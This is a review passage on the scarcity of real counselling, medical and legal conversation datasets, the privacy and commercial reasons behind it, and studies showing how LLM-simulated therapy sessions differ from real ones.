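Researchers often compare a model's emotional support with the human support in ESConv, because anyone can download the dataset. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the example of real conversation, but warns that its supporters are not counsellors. To build it, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, recruited crowd workers as both supporters and help-seekers. Of the 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training tutorial. The help-seekers discussed their own problems, which were current in about three-quarters of the conversations. The project aimed for the kind of support that friends and relatives give. The supporters talk about their own experience, which professional counselling norms discourage, in 9.4% of their messages.

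Two other English collections come from videos. AnnoMI contains performed demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as drinking. HOPE contains counselling videos from YouTube. *Speaker and Time-aware Joint Contextual Learning for Dialogue-act Classification in Counselling Conversations* (2021), the paper on HOPE, calls these videos therapy sessions, but Steigerwald and colleagues describe them as demonstrations by professionals, so the clients may not have been real.

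Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatCounselor*, built Psych8k from 260 hour-long conversations between real clients and psychologists. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026) counts 8,187 question-and-answer pairs in the dataset, or about 31 for each hour of conversation. Each pair gives a model one statement of a problem and one reply, but not what the client said next.

MentalChat16K contains less real conversation than its description suggests. Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025) had 378 transcripts from a trial of problem-solving therapy for people caring for a dying relative. To avoid uploading the transcripts to a company, they ran a small language model on their own machines and used it to condense each page into one exchange between caregiver and coach. This produced 6,338 pairs, and GPT-3.5 generated the other 9,775, about 60% of the collection. In the pairs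 from real sessions, the coach's answers average about 236 words, whereas a supporter's message in ESConv averages 20. A model trained on these pairs would learn to answer at length, even though the coaches spoke in ordinary conversational turns.

PsyDial is built from a private archive of typed counselling sessions in Chinese. It keeps the order of the real sessions and an edited version of the counsellors' turns. A language model rewrote everything the clients had said, using help-seeking posts by other people. Experts replaced identifying details in the counsellors' turns, and the model then edited the counsellors' wording to fit the new client turns.

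*DiaCBT* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoided confidential records by using 53 transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy from the American Psychological Association's website and a textbook. Instructors use these cases to train new therapists, so the sessions are probably tidier than average. The set is also small, and the project used it mainly as examples from which a model could generate more transcripts.

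| Collection | Who is speaking | Size | Average turns or messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Trained crowd workers and help-seekers | 1,300 chats | 29.5 |
| AnnoMI | Counsellors and clients in performed demonstrations | 133 sessions | 72.9 |
| HOPE | Counsellors and clients in YouTube videos | 212 sessions | About 61 |
| GEMCo | Counsellors with role-players, or counsellors writing both sides | 86 e-mail threads | 8.5 |
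| Psych8k | Real clients and psychologists, reworked by a model | 8,187 pairs | 2 |
| MentalChat16K, real part | Real caregivers and coaches, condensed by a model | 6,338 pairs | 2 |
| PsyDial | Real counsellors, with clients written by a model | 2,382 sessions | 75.6 |
| DiaCBT's source material | Therapists and clients in published teaching cases | 53 transcripts | 279.5 |

Much larger collections of real conversations exist, but outsiders can't download them. Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service, restricts access to a collection of more than 80,000 conversations. *CARE* (2026) trained a model on anonymised chats from Sahar, a suicide-prevention service for Hebrew and Arabic speakers. *CUEMPATHY* (2024) describes 428 recorded sessions between trainee therapists and members of the public in Hong Kong. The largest collection of therapy transcripts among these sources belongs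 to Eleos Health, a company that sells note-taking software. In *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets*, Mor Naim, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues analysed 22,337 de-identified transcripts that the company had gathered from 50 American treatment programmes.

The amount of this material is easy to underestimate. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) covers 89 collections, most of them private. The public ones mostly contain brain scans and recordings of brain activity. The review identifies only one collection suited to training a model to give therapeutic replies, a restricted Chinese set of 38 recordings called MEDIC. But its search focused mainly on particular disorders and on data that combines text with sound or images. It doesn't list the Hong Kong sessions or the Eleos transcripts, so its count of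 one is better evidence of how hard these collections are to find than of how many exist.

Published claims about access aren't always reliable. *OnCoCo 1.0* (2025) reports that a collection of 22,719 labelled counselling utterances was not publicly available, although publications about the collection had said it was.

### Medicine and law

Many open recordings of medical consultations are also acted. In PriMock57, clinicians hold 57 mock primary-care appointments. ACI-Bench, a collection for testing software that drafts doctors' notes, has 207 role-played visits. The largest open sets of real exchanges come from websites where doctors answer patients' questions. MedDialog, for example, has more than three million exchanges in Chinese and about a quarter of a million in English. The patients type to a doctor who can't examine them, and many of the exchanges are short.

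Hospitals hold far more writing about patients than recordings of them. MIMIC-IV, a de-identified archive from a Boston hospital that approved researchers can use, contains about 330,000 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports. One private collection in the review by Mandal and colleagues covers six million visits by a million American students. A note might record that a patient "denies suicidal thoughts", but it won't usually show how the doctor asked or whether the patient hesitated. Models can therefore learn much more from notes about what doctors conclude than about how they find it out.

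The open legal collections contain even less private conversation. Harvard's Caselaw Access Project has put more than six million American court decisions online, and CUAD, a collection for training models to review contracts, consists of 510 agreements that companies filed with the US securities regulator. Neither includes the meetings in which clients explained their problems to their lawyers. The closest widely used material is public advice, such as posts from Reddit's legal advice forum, where people describe their disputes to strangers who may not be lawyers.

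Legal interviewing has no well-known inventory like those for counselling. Law school clinics and legal aid organisations may have recordings of interviews that outsiders have never counted. The big open legal collections are made of finished documents, in which a lawyer or judge has already turned somebody's account into an argument or a ruling.

### What the open collections leave out

Length is the easiest omission to measure. *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling* (2023) reports that real 50-minute counselling sessions, typed in Mandarin, averaged 78 utterances, compared with about 30 in ESConv. Spoken therapy can be much longer. DiaCBT's published transcripts average 279.5 utterances, while the artificial sessions generated from them average 53, so a whole course of five artificial sessions is slightly shorter than one average original.

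The open sets also rarely follow the same client over time. The trainees and clients in the Hong Kong recordings met between 6 and 16 times. *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (2024) uses data from 859 sessions with 82 clients, or about ten sessions per client. A model needs sequences like these to learn how a therapist returns to something a client avoided a month earlier, because single sessions can't show that, even if they are realistic.

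Conversations that fail are missing partly because researchers remove them. Liu, Zheng and colleagues collected 2,472 chats for ESConv and first discarded those that the help-seeker had abandoned or that had fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. The main test for the rest included a drop of at least one point in the help-seeker's distress on a five-point scale. The 1,053 chats in their paper passed this or a related check, and average distress in them fell from 4.04 to 2.14. The public release now has 1,300 chats. These rules make sense for a collection of good examples, but they leave a model trained on ESConv with very few examples of people who were as unhappy at the end of a chat as at the start.

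Real clients often stop replying. In the German e-mail counselling that Steigerwald and colleagues studied, 29 of the 124 real conversations ended after at most two messages, typically an enquiry and the counsellor's answer. All 86 conversations they could release run to the end. A counsellor's first reply is especially important when it may be the last, but the released set can't show which replies led clients to stop replying. AnnoMI includes 23 demonstrations of poor counselling, but the mistakes in them were acted deliberately.

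Resistance and ruptures are also scarce. A rupture is a strain or breakdown in the client-therapist relationship, for instance when a client feels judged and goes quiet. ESConv's designers left out challenging, which means pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs, because they considered it too difficult for people without professional experience. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) notes that ESConv also lacks immediacy, in which a counsellor talks about what is happening in the moment between them and the client. Without these techniques, clients have fewer occasions to object, and supporters have fewer ruptures to repair. Researchers have studied ruptures in real transcripts, but the work Mayer and colleagues cite used in-house data.

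Even datasets made from recordings of real sessions lose silences. A therapist may wait half a minute for a client to go on, but in a typed chat this looks the same as slow typing. The Eleos transcripts give times for each stretch of speech, but not for pauses within it. A model that condenses a page of transcript into one question and one answer is likely to drop the hesitations too. AnnoMI's transcripts do keep short responses such as "Right" and "Okay", which are a large part of how a therapist shows they are listening.

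Most of the dialogue collections that Steigerwald and colleagues list are in English. German has more than 100 million speakers, yet they found no earlier public set of complete e-mail counselling conversations in German. *Psy-Insight* (2025) describes a shortage of good multi-turn counselling conversations in Chinese. The influential Chinese collection PsyQA pairs each question with a single long answer. *AROMA* (2026) lists a Japanese set, KokoroChat, but it consists of role-play. Smaller languages have even less data, and clients who speak them might also be easier to recognise.

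The real sessions that reach researchers come from narrow groups. Of the 421 caregivers who gave demographic details in the MentalChat16K trial, 415 were women, and about 88% of those women were white. The project with 859 typed sessions excluded people with severe depression, anxiety or psychiatric symptoms, to protect them. *Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) based its artificial dialogues on 76 real sessions from only six patients at one American university clinic. A model can learn about the course of therapy from that many sessions, but six patients are too few to represent the range of people who seek it.

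### The conversations that developers already hold

AI companies also get sensitive conversations from what people type to their chatbots. The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski anticipated this kind of collection before chatbots became popular, in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018). She calls it the "build-it" model, in which a company offers a service that people want and receives training data in return. Her example was Facebook, whose users supplied messages and photographs, while what chatbot users supply is closer to a consultation.

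Companies generally train on consumers' conversations unless the user objects. In 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six large American developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and concluded that all six appeared to do this by default. ChatGPT users can change a setting to stop OpenAI from training on their future conversations. Google lets people turn off the activity record for its Gemini app, but human reviewers read a sample of the chats, and the company has kept those for up to three years. Anthropic generally did not train on consumer chats until autumn 2025, when it began asking users to choose whether to allow it. The permission was on by default, and the company said it would keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed.

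OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data by default. A hospital that buys a business product can therefore keep its patients' conversations out of training, but a patient who uses the free version at home has to opt out in the settings.

The companies have also made stricter promises about their health products. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space where people can connect their medical records, and said it would not use conversations there to train its foundation models. Anthropic made a similar promise that month about health data that users connect to Claude. But someone who types "I feel worthless" into an ordinary chat is still under the ordinary terms, and may not think of the message as health data. The best-protected conversations are therefore likely to be about test results and prescriptions, while much of the talk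 about loneliness, marriages and despair remains available for training.

Chatbot logs contain messages from real people in distress, the side of the conversation that PsyDial had to invent. Developers can learn from them how people describe their troubles, at what hour, in which languages, and after how many messages they mention what was worrying them. The replies, however, come from a language model rather than a professional, and a model fine-tuned on its own logged replies will tend to relearn its existing habits.

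Feedback from clinicians can correct some of those habits, but the user's later messages in the log are still reactions to the old chatbot's replies. If the chatbot nearly always offered advice, the log contains few examples of what the same person would have said to a therapist who waited before advising.

Researchers outside the companies have also begun to use this material. *AROMA* places people's conversations with chatbots about personal issues alongside peer support and counselling, and labels each collection by who is speaking. These labels matter more as the share of chatbot conversations grows, because a developer may have millions of conversations about depression but none between a client and a therapist.

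### How much of the gap comes from privacy rules

Levendowski's work on copyright offers a general account of how law can shape a model through its data. Developers risk being sued if they use protected works, so they turn to what she calls "biased, low-friction data", which is easy to get and legally safe even when everyone knows it is unrepresentative.

Levendowski's main example is the Enron emails. Enron was a Texas energy company that collapsed after a huge accounting fraud, and in 2003 a federal regulator put 1.6 million of its employees' emails online. An MIT professor bought the raw files for $10,000 and released a version that computers could read easily. The employees may still own the copyright in what they wrote, but they are very unlikely to sue. Since hardly any other large set of real emails was available, researchers used the emails to develop spam filters and other software.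 As she points out, Enron's employees aren't representative of people who write emails in region, income, race or gender.

ESConv's position in research on emotional support is similar to that of the Enron emails. It is easy to obtain, carries little legal risk and differs in known ways from the conversations researchers would prefer to study. Privacy rules plausibly help explain its popularity, as copyright does for the Enron emails. But the Enron emails were real private messages, published without their writers' agreement, whereas ESConv's participants knew they were producing data. Counselling researchers have mostly accepted less realistic data to avoid exposing anyone.

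Levendowski's remedy would also add few therapy conversations to the datasets. She argues that fair use, an exception in American copyright law, should allow developers to train on protected works. That might let them use published teaching sessions, such as those the American Psychological Association distributes, but clinics would still have to follow HIPAA, and therapists would still have to keep their promises of secrecy.

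Privacy is clearly the main obstacle in some cases. Steigerwald and colleagues had 124 usable real conversations but could publish only summary statistics about them. PsyDial started with complete sessions and rewrote every client turn to make a release possible. Both projects already had the conversations, so the cost of collecting them can't explain why the originals weren't released.

Privacy rules don't fully explain why recordings of medical appointments are scarce. HIPAA treats a doctor's note and a recording of the same appointment much alike, yet researchers can get millions of notes and very few recordings. Doctors have to write notes, while until recently almost nobody recorded appointments. Conversations are also harder to de-identify, so privacy accounts for part of the difference.

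Recording and preparing conversations is also expensive. Mayer and colleagues note that someone must check every transcript for identifying events, and that transcribing sessions by hand takes more time and money than using software. But when Mor Naim and colleagues checked 100 of the Eleos transcripts by hand, 36 had problems such as unreadable passages, speakers mistaken for one another or a suspiciously short recording. Some files contained hallway conversations or a television instead of a session.

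Commercial interest probably keeps some data closed even after the legal obstacle is gone. Eleos had de-identified its transcripts before the researchers received them, so HIPAA may no longer prevent the company from publishing them. But clients and therapists had agreed to secondary research by the company, which is a narrower permission than public release. The large archive of sessions is also valuable to Eleos, which sells software for therapists. An outsider can't tell which reason matters more. Talkspace, an online therapy company, also keeps its session data private. AI researchers often withhold data even when no patients are involved. Levendowski cites a survey in which fewer than 30% of 400 conference papers disclosed their training data.

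Other gaps have nothing to do with confidentiality. ESConv excludes unfinished chats and the counselling technique of challenging by design, and the researchers who excluded severely ill clients did so for the clients' safety. Relaxing privacy rules would not by itself restore any of these conversations. It would have the most effect where an organisation already stores complete sessions, as text-based crisis lines and online counselling platforms do, and much less in a private office where the only record is the therapist's notes.

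Clinics are adopting AI scribes, and once a clinic transcribes every appointment, the cost of recording no longer keeps those conversations out of datasets.

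## How simulated conversations differ from real ones

Researchers who can't obtain real sessions can use synthetic role-play, in which a language model plays the client, the professional or both. This can produce thousands of conversations without anyone breaking a confidence. Most of them read smoothly, but they develop differently from human conversations. Generated clients tend to explain everything early, and how they feel next depends less on what the counsellor has just said.

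### How a model writes a session

The simplest method is to have one model write both parts, like a script. Gong and colleagues describe its use in CACTUS, an English collection of 31,577 dialogues. The developers began with a negative thought and a healthier version of it. One model wrote an intake form for an imaginary client and chose three techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that could lead from the first thought to the second. Another model then wrote the whole conversation in a single pass. The developers had considered giving each part to a separate model, but human evaluators found the scripts more natural. The drawback is that the model has the counsellor's plan in its input when it writes the client's lines.

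When two models take turns, neither has access to the other's next line. In SimPsyDial, a collection of 1,000 Chinese conversations, one copy of GPT-4 plays the person who wrote a real help-seeking post, and a second copy plays the counsellor. The conversation stops when the counsellor uses a farewell phrase from a list. Gong and colleagues also built their own pairs of models, whose conversations often ran until they hit a limit on the number of turns. The client model occasionally drifted into the counsellor's role.

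Either method can start from information about real people. For PsychEval, GPT-5 turned 369 case reports from Chinese psychology journals into courses of six to ten sessions. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) used real clients' questionnaires and ran open models locally, which avoids sending the answers to an outside company. A questionnaire can make the simulated client's symptoms realistic, but it doesn't record how the real client talks about them.

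PsyDial protects clients' privacy by keeping the real counsellor's words and regenerating only the client's. The model that wrote the client's lines had access to the counsellor's later turns, so the client's answers may fit questions that the counsellor had not yet asked.

### Clients who say too much too soon

Length is the easiest difference to measure. Qi and Inaba counted exchanges, each of one client turn and one counsellor turn. Four fully generated collections averaged 5.6 to 18.1 exchanges per conversation, while three with human counsellors averaged 35.5 to 37.8. One of these three is KokoroChat, a Japanese set of hour-long typed role-plays in which trained counsellors play both parts.

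Developers can get longer simulated conversations by asking for them. The conversations that Gong and colleagues generated in a single pass average 86.6 utterances, almost three times the average in ESConv. But asking for more length hardly changed how the client's distress developed during the conversation.

How the client talks is harder to change. Clients in KokoroChat start with short messages, write longer ones as the session develops, and become brief again near the end. Generated clients tend to write their longest messages at the start. PsyDial's clients do the same, even though they are answering real counsellors.

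Qi and Inaba reproduce a dialogue from CPsyCounD, a collection of generated Chinese counselling dialogues, in which the client opens with a dispute over shares in a friend's restaurant. By the third message, the client has mentioned once being close to suicide. The counsellor replies that this seems to have had a big effect and asks how the client feels now, but never asks whether the client is currently having suicidal thoughts. Later, the counsellor asks what the client hopes for in an ideal marriage, although nobody has mentioned a marriage.

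Generated clients also almost never give the small signals, such as "mm-hm", that show someone is listening. These make up 8.8% of client utterances in KokoroChat and 12.5% in AnnoMI, the collection of performed demonstrations. In samples from the four generated collections, Qi and Inaba's labelling model found only one among about 26,500 utterances. Requests for advice make up 5 to 13% of client utterances in the three generated Chinese collections, about 1% in the two human collections, and 0.4% in CACTUS, the other generated collection. Open resistance is uncommon everywhere, at 1 to 2% with human clients and below 1% with generated ones. The labels are imperfect, since the model agreed only moderately with two human annotators.

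The people playing clients in KokoroChat and AnnoMI were also acting, so these figures compare human role-play with machine role-play. The same is true of an experiment with German students in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026). It compared 64 chats in which a fellow student played the client with 74 in which a model did. The human role-players used 59% of their sentences to explore and clarify the problem, while the model used 45%. The model devoted 18% of its sentences to solutions, compared with 11% for the human role-players.

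The student counsellors also behaved differently. With the simulated client, they spent a smaller share of their sentences steering the conversation (12% instead of 23%) and a larger share on the facts of the problem (36% instead of 26%). A simulated client may therefore change the human side of a transcript. However, the two sets of chats took place on different platforms and with partly different groups of students. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, is also several generations old.

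Newer models playing clients can reveal about as much personal information as human clients do, but they reveal different things. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, drew 240 profiles from a US national health survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, and GPT-5.4 played a chatbot that couldn't see the profile. A licensed psychotherapist helped write the instructions, which told the client to speak casually and keep personal details private by default. GPT-5.4 then checked these conversations and those in HOPE, the collection of counselling videos, for 21 personal facts. It found evidence of 9.03 per generated conversation and 9.11 per HOPE conversation.

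The totals were nearly equal, but 17 of the 21 facts appeared at significantly different rates. The severity of the client's depression could be inferred from 86% of the generated conversations and 27% of those in HOPE. The client's sex could be inferred from 25% of the generated conversations and 86% of those in HOPE, and age from 47% and 88%. Human clients incidentally reveal such details when they mention a husband, a school or a job, whereas the simulated clients mostly talked about their symptoms. Some of the gap may come from the setting, since people may speak differently to a chatbot than to a counsellor on video.

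### The course of distress

Gong and colleagues made the broadest comparison of how conversations unfold. They studied what they call process fidelity, which is how closely a conversation's turn-by-turn development matches that of real ones, regardless of how it ends. They compared ten datasets: ESConv, AnnoMI, PsyDial, four published synthetic collections, and three sets they generated, totalling 2,050 conversations. They used ESConv as the reference for real conversations.

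The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna give every turn one of 38 emotion labels, then converted the labels on client turns into a distress score. Each counsellor turn also received one of eight strategy labels, such as question, affirmation or suggestion. On a sample of 705 client turns, two other models chose the same emotion as Luna 67 to 70% of the time, so the labels are fairly stable across models, though a clinician might have chosen others.

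In ESConv, 95% of conversations begin with the client in a negative mood and 67% end with a positive one. Some synthetic collections end positively more often, and others less often. PsyChain, in which several models collaborate on each conversation, ends positively 88% of the time, compared with only 20% for the researchers' main set of two-model conversations. The client's mood changed even less in an earlier batch, staying in the same category (negative, neutral or positive) throughout 57% of the conversations.

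Much of this variation comes from how developers set up the generator. PsychEval instructs its generator to give clients fluctuating emotions and some resistance, and its clients change mood between turns more often than ESConv's. In CACTUS and SimPsyDial, clients often go straight from self-doubt to hope. Clients also varied by model. In the single-pass set, GPT-4o's clients began less distressed than those of the other two models and improved about twice as much.

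Each method also tends to produce similar conversations. When the researchers sorted the clients' distress curves into five shapes, the most common shape covered 30% of ESConv. In the early two-model batch, 93% of the curves had the same shape, with high distress that never resolved. A developer who generated ten times as many conversations this way would mostly get more with the same pattern.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, studied emotion with a simpler tool, a dictionary that scores words for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. They moved a ten-word window through each transcript and tracked the average score. Their human sample, RealCBT, consisted of 76 videos labelled as CBT sessions, from sites such as YouTube and Vimeo. They compared the 58 videos about the three most common problems with ten matched samples from CACTUS.

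Emotional intensity varied much more in the human sessions than in the generated ones. The human counsellors also varied more than the generated counsellors in both intensity and pleasantness. The evidence about clients is weaker, because human clients' intensity was significantly more variable in only six of the ten samples, and the pleasantness of generated clients' words tended to vary slightly more than that of human clients' words. The study's general conclusion that real sessions are emotionally richer is therefore better supported for counsellors and whole conversations than for clients.

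In the HOPE comparison, by contrast, one of the largest differences was between the simulated and real clients. Wang, Keedy and colleagues applied a version of the same dictionary to clients' turns and found that the simulated clients' emotions fluctuated far less from turn to turn, although their average intensity was about the same. The two studies may disagree because CACTUS scripts a recovery when generating conversations and the HOPE comparison did not. They also measured variation differently, one within ten-word windows and the other between whole turns.

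Neither set of videos is a reliable sample of real therapy. The RealCBT researchers judged a video's credibility partly by its views, likes and channel, none of which can distinguish a client from a good actor. Even a real client who agrees to appear on YouTube may behave differently from one who expects confidentiality.

### Whether the speakers respond to each other

A client can improve at a realistic pace without reacting to the counsellor at all. To test for this, Gong and colleagues took every sequence of a client turn, a counsellor turn and the client's next turn. They asked how much the counsellor's turn tells us about the client's next state once we know the current one. The measure is called conditional mutual information:

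I(X; Y′ | Y) = Σ p(y, x, y′) · log₂ [p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y)]

Here Y is the client's current distress level (low, medium or high), Y′ is the level in the next turn, and X is the counsellor's strategy or emotion.

For example, suppose that a distressed client has an even chance of feeling better in the next turn, and that half of the counsellor's replies are warm and half neutral. If relief is equally likely after both, knowing the counsellor's tone doesn't help us predict it, and the measure is 0 bits. If relief follows every warm reply and no neutral one, we can predict it perfectly from the tone, and the measure is 1 bit. Human conversation is much closer to 0. The figure for the counsellor's emotion in ESConv is about 0.019 bits, which in this example would mean that the client improved after 58% of warm replies and 42% of neutral ones. For conversations that GPT-4o wrote under the researchers'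 original instructions, the figure is about 0.001 bits, equivalent to 52% and 48%.

The raw measure can be misleading, because both speakers may change as a conversation progresses without influencing each other. If counsellors always ask questions early and make suggestions late, and clients always start sad and finish hopeful, suggestions will predict hope even if neither speaker responds to the other. The researchers therefore shuffled the counsellor turns among moments when clients had the same level of distress and were in the same fifth of a conversation. They subtracted the average result of these shuffles from the raw measure, which also removes most of what chance alone would produce.

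The table shows the corrected figures for nine of the collections, how many conversations end positively, and how much of the counsellor's talk uses the two most common strategies.

| Collection | Who writes it | Positive endings | Two commonest strategies | Strategy coupling (bits) | Emotion coupling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Two people | 67% | 44% | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI | Two people, performing | 28% | 62% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
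| PsyDial | Real counsellor, generated client | 57% | 53% | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS | One model, from a plan | 78% | 59% | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval | One model, from case reports | 48% | 94% | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| SimPsyDial | Two models | 84% | 67% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | Several models | 88% | 71% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Two-model set | Two models | 20% | 86% | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Single-pass set | One model | 61% | 68% | 0.014 | 0.007 |

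All the synthetic collections have significantly weaker emotion coupling than ESConv, but CACTUS and PsychEval match it on strategy. Gong and colleagues attribute this match to authorship, because one model wrote both speakers' lines from a plan and could make the client's next answer suit the counsellor's move. That explanation is plausible and may also apply to PsyDial's emotion score. But they did not test it separately, and the single-pass set, which also has one author, scores much lower.

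AnnoMI's low scores are another reason for caution. People spoke both parts in AnnoMI, yet its strategy coupling is lower than SimPsyDial's. A low score can therefore reflect the kind of conversation as well as a machine's failure to respond. Motivational interviewing often concerns habits such as drinking, so many AnnoMI clients don't start out in acute distress. The measure also shows only that one turn helps predict another, and a counsellor's reply may predict relief without causing it.

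### What better instructions can change

To test whether the generators simply needed clearer instructions, Gong and colleagues generated 100 conversations with their original single-pass prompt and, for each problem they wanted to fix, 100 with an improved version. In one addition, they told GPT-4o that a client should not recover just because the conversation was nearing its end. In another, they told it to make the client's mood depend on whether the counsellor's last message was warm or detached.

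Instructions about the overall course of the conversation helped. The first sign of recovery came 38% of the way through instead of 26%, closer to the 56% in ESConv. Positive endings rose from 53% to 58%, and clients who had begun to recover were more likely to stay that way. The mix of distress curves also moved closer to ESConv's. With only 100 conversations in each group, some of these changes may be smaller than they look.

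Instructions about how the speakers should respond to each other made little difference. Emotion coupling rose from 0.001 to 0.002 bits, compared with 0.019 in ESConv. Strategy coupling rose from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, a third of ESConv's level. The average fall in distress after a counsellor's turn didn't change, remaining less than a quarter of the human figure.

The counsellor's range of strategies barely widened either. Affirmation and suggestions filled 79.8% of its turns under the original prompt and 78.5% after the model was told to vary its replies. The study's summary gives 34.6% for ESConv, which appears to be the share of the same two strategies in the human chats. But ESConv's supporters use questions and affirmation most, and those two fill 43.8% of their turns, so the difference in range is large but somewhat smaller than the summary implies.

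More recent models did not solve the problem. The researchers repeated the tests with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all three, the new instructions reduced the share of the client's improvement that came in the last fifth of the conversation. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that share fell from 81% to 63%, compared with 50% in ESConv. Claude and Gemini also spread their strategies a little more evenly. But all three models closed less than 15% of the gap in strategy coupling, emotion coupling and relief after each turn. Under the original prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol's distress curves were also less varied than those of the much older GPT-4o. 72% of them had the same shape, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

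Qi and Inaba tried giving the generator a detailed plan. They trained a model on 1,006 highly rated KokoroChat sessions to predict a sequence of moves for both speakers, such as an open question followed by a short answer. A second model used the sequence to expand a brief synthetic dialogue into a full session. Two other language models scored the results from 0 to 5 for completeness, the counsellor's interventions and the client's participation. Dialogues from one collection, SmileChat, averaged 2.49 when the generator lengthened them without a plan and 4.28 when it followed one.

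A plan made for a different conversation scored 3.56, so more than half of the improvement came from having some human-like sequence, whether or not it suited the client's problem. A better sequence of moves is still useful, but these scores don't establish that the client's feelings had begun to depend on what the counsellor said.

### Clinical mistakes in fluent text

A transcript can have every surface feature of therapy and still contain mistakes a clinician would notice. These mistakes matter most in treatments with strict procedures. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the client closes their eyes and retells the traumatic event in the present tense. The therapist asks for a distress rating about every five minutes and otherwise avoids interrupting, so the fear has time to subside.

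*How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 real therapy transcripts with 200 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a standard readability scale, the real sessions scored 88.1 and the synthetic ones 89.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had merged consecutive turns by the same speaker, which forces speakers to alternate, so the near-perfect alternation in both sets is little evidence that the conversations are alike.

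Real turns averaged 68.7 words and synthetic turns 22.9. The gap in standard deviation was even wider, at 136 words for real turns and 19 for synthetic ones. Real clients sometimes talk for minutes while they relive an event, and the synthetic clients never spoke for that long.

The researchers also annotated examples of departures from the treatment guidelines, and a licensed psychotherapist reviewed them. In one, the therapist tells the client midway through the exposure, "That's a really powerful insight," a seemingly kind remark that pulls the client out of the memory too soon. In others, the therapist takes over telling the story, lets the client avoid the subject, or mishandles the distress ratings. These are failures of protocol fidelity, which is how closely a response follows the steps of a tested treatment. The examples show what can go wrong but not how often, and the researchers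 did not check whether independent annotators would agree on them.

The study's automatic measures of treatment quality support a different conclusion from the one the paper draws. The paper reports "strong alignment" between real and synthetic sessions on measures such as emotional engagement and the handling of avoidance because the statistical tests gave very small p-values, but a small p-value in these tests is evidence that the two sets differ. The paper also treats the change in distress ratings over a session as a weakness because the test found no significant difference. The evidence that synthetic therapists monitor distress badly therefore comes from the annotated examples, and the automatic measures are not evidence for or against it.

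Practitioners can also find a simulated client convincing when its language differs from that of real clients. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions*, Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues (2025) asked 16 mental health professionals to hold sessions with two GPT-4 clients, one anxious and one depressed. After 14 of the 15 sessions with the anxious client, the professional judged its story coherent and convincing. The researchers then compared the transcripts with real sessions from an Australian online chat service. Three of eight language features linked to anxiety differed significantly, including how often clients mentioned family, as did four of nine linked to depression. This is one of the few comparisons with real clients who had come for help. But it covers only two simulated characters, and word counts capture little of how a session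 unfolds.

Asking another model to judge realism is cheaper than asking people, but less dependable. *PatientAct* (2026) compared ratings of simulated clients by people and by GPT-5.4 under the same guidelines, and the rankings differed. GPT-5.4 rated one system especially high on resistance, perhaps because that system scripts resistance explicitly, which makes it easier for a model to recognise. A developer who filters synthetic sessions with such a judge may keep the sessions in which the acting is most obvious.

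### Simulated patients in medicine

Simulated medical conversations can be too long. *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* compared several models' dialogues with published figures for real appointments. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 3,700 words per visit, or roughly 30 minutes of speech, while American primary care visits average 11 to 18 minutes. The split of talk between doctor and patient was close to normal. The dialogues scored well for realism, but they left out the interruptions that patients often experience. A model trained on them would see doctors let patients finish speaking more often than real doctors do.

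Simulated patients may also be better than real ones at getting help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared real people with simulated users played by a model. Both used a chatbot to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario and where to seek care. The simulated users did better on average and varied much less. In 26 of 30 sets of ten conversations, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted how real people would do in the same scenario with the same chatbot.

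These comparisons cover counselling and medicine, but not lawyers' interviews with clients. A simulated client who volunteers every relevant fact at the start would remove much of the difficulty of such an interview.

### What counts as real

The main weakness of the comparison by Gong and colleagues is its use of ESConv as the human reference. ESConv contains peer support chats rather than confidential therapy, and its developers kept mostly chats in which the help-seeker's distress had fallen. A synthetic collection in which distress falls less often is less like ESConv, but it could be more like typical conversations at a clinic.

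The size of the gap between synthetic and real conversations can depend on which real conversations are used for comparison. Synthetic counsellors talk about themselves in at most 2.5% of their turns, which is closer to the 1.2% in PsyDial, whose counsellor turns come from professional sessions, than to the 12% for ESConv's supporters. The difference from ESConv therefore need not be a failure of the generators.

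Synthetic conversations can also look less realistic when compared with a reference other than ESConv. The generators appear to do reasonably well against ESConv, where crowd workers reflect feelings in 3.4% of their turns, compared with 0.3% to 4.1% in the synthetic collections. But PsyDial's counsellors do so in 14.8% of their turns. That figure isn't a universal professional rate, because the sessions were in Chinese and a model had edited the wording of the turns. Still, it suggests that crowd workers are a poor standard for reflecting feelings, a skill that many counselling textbooks teach first.

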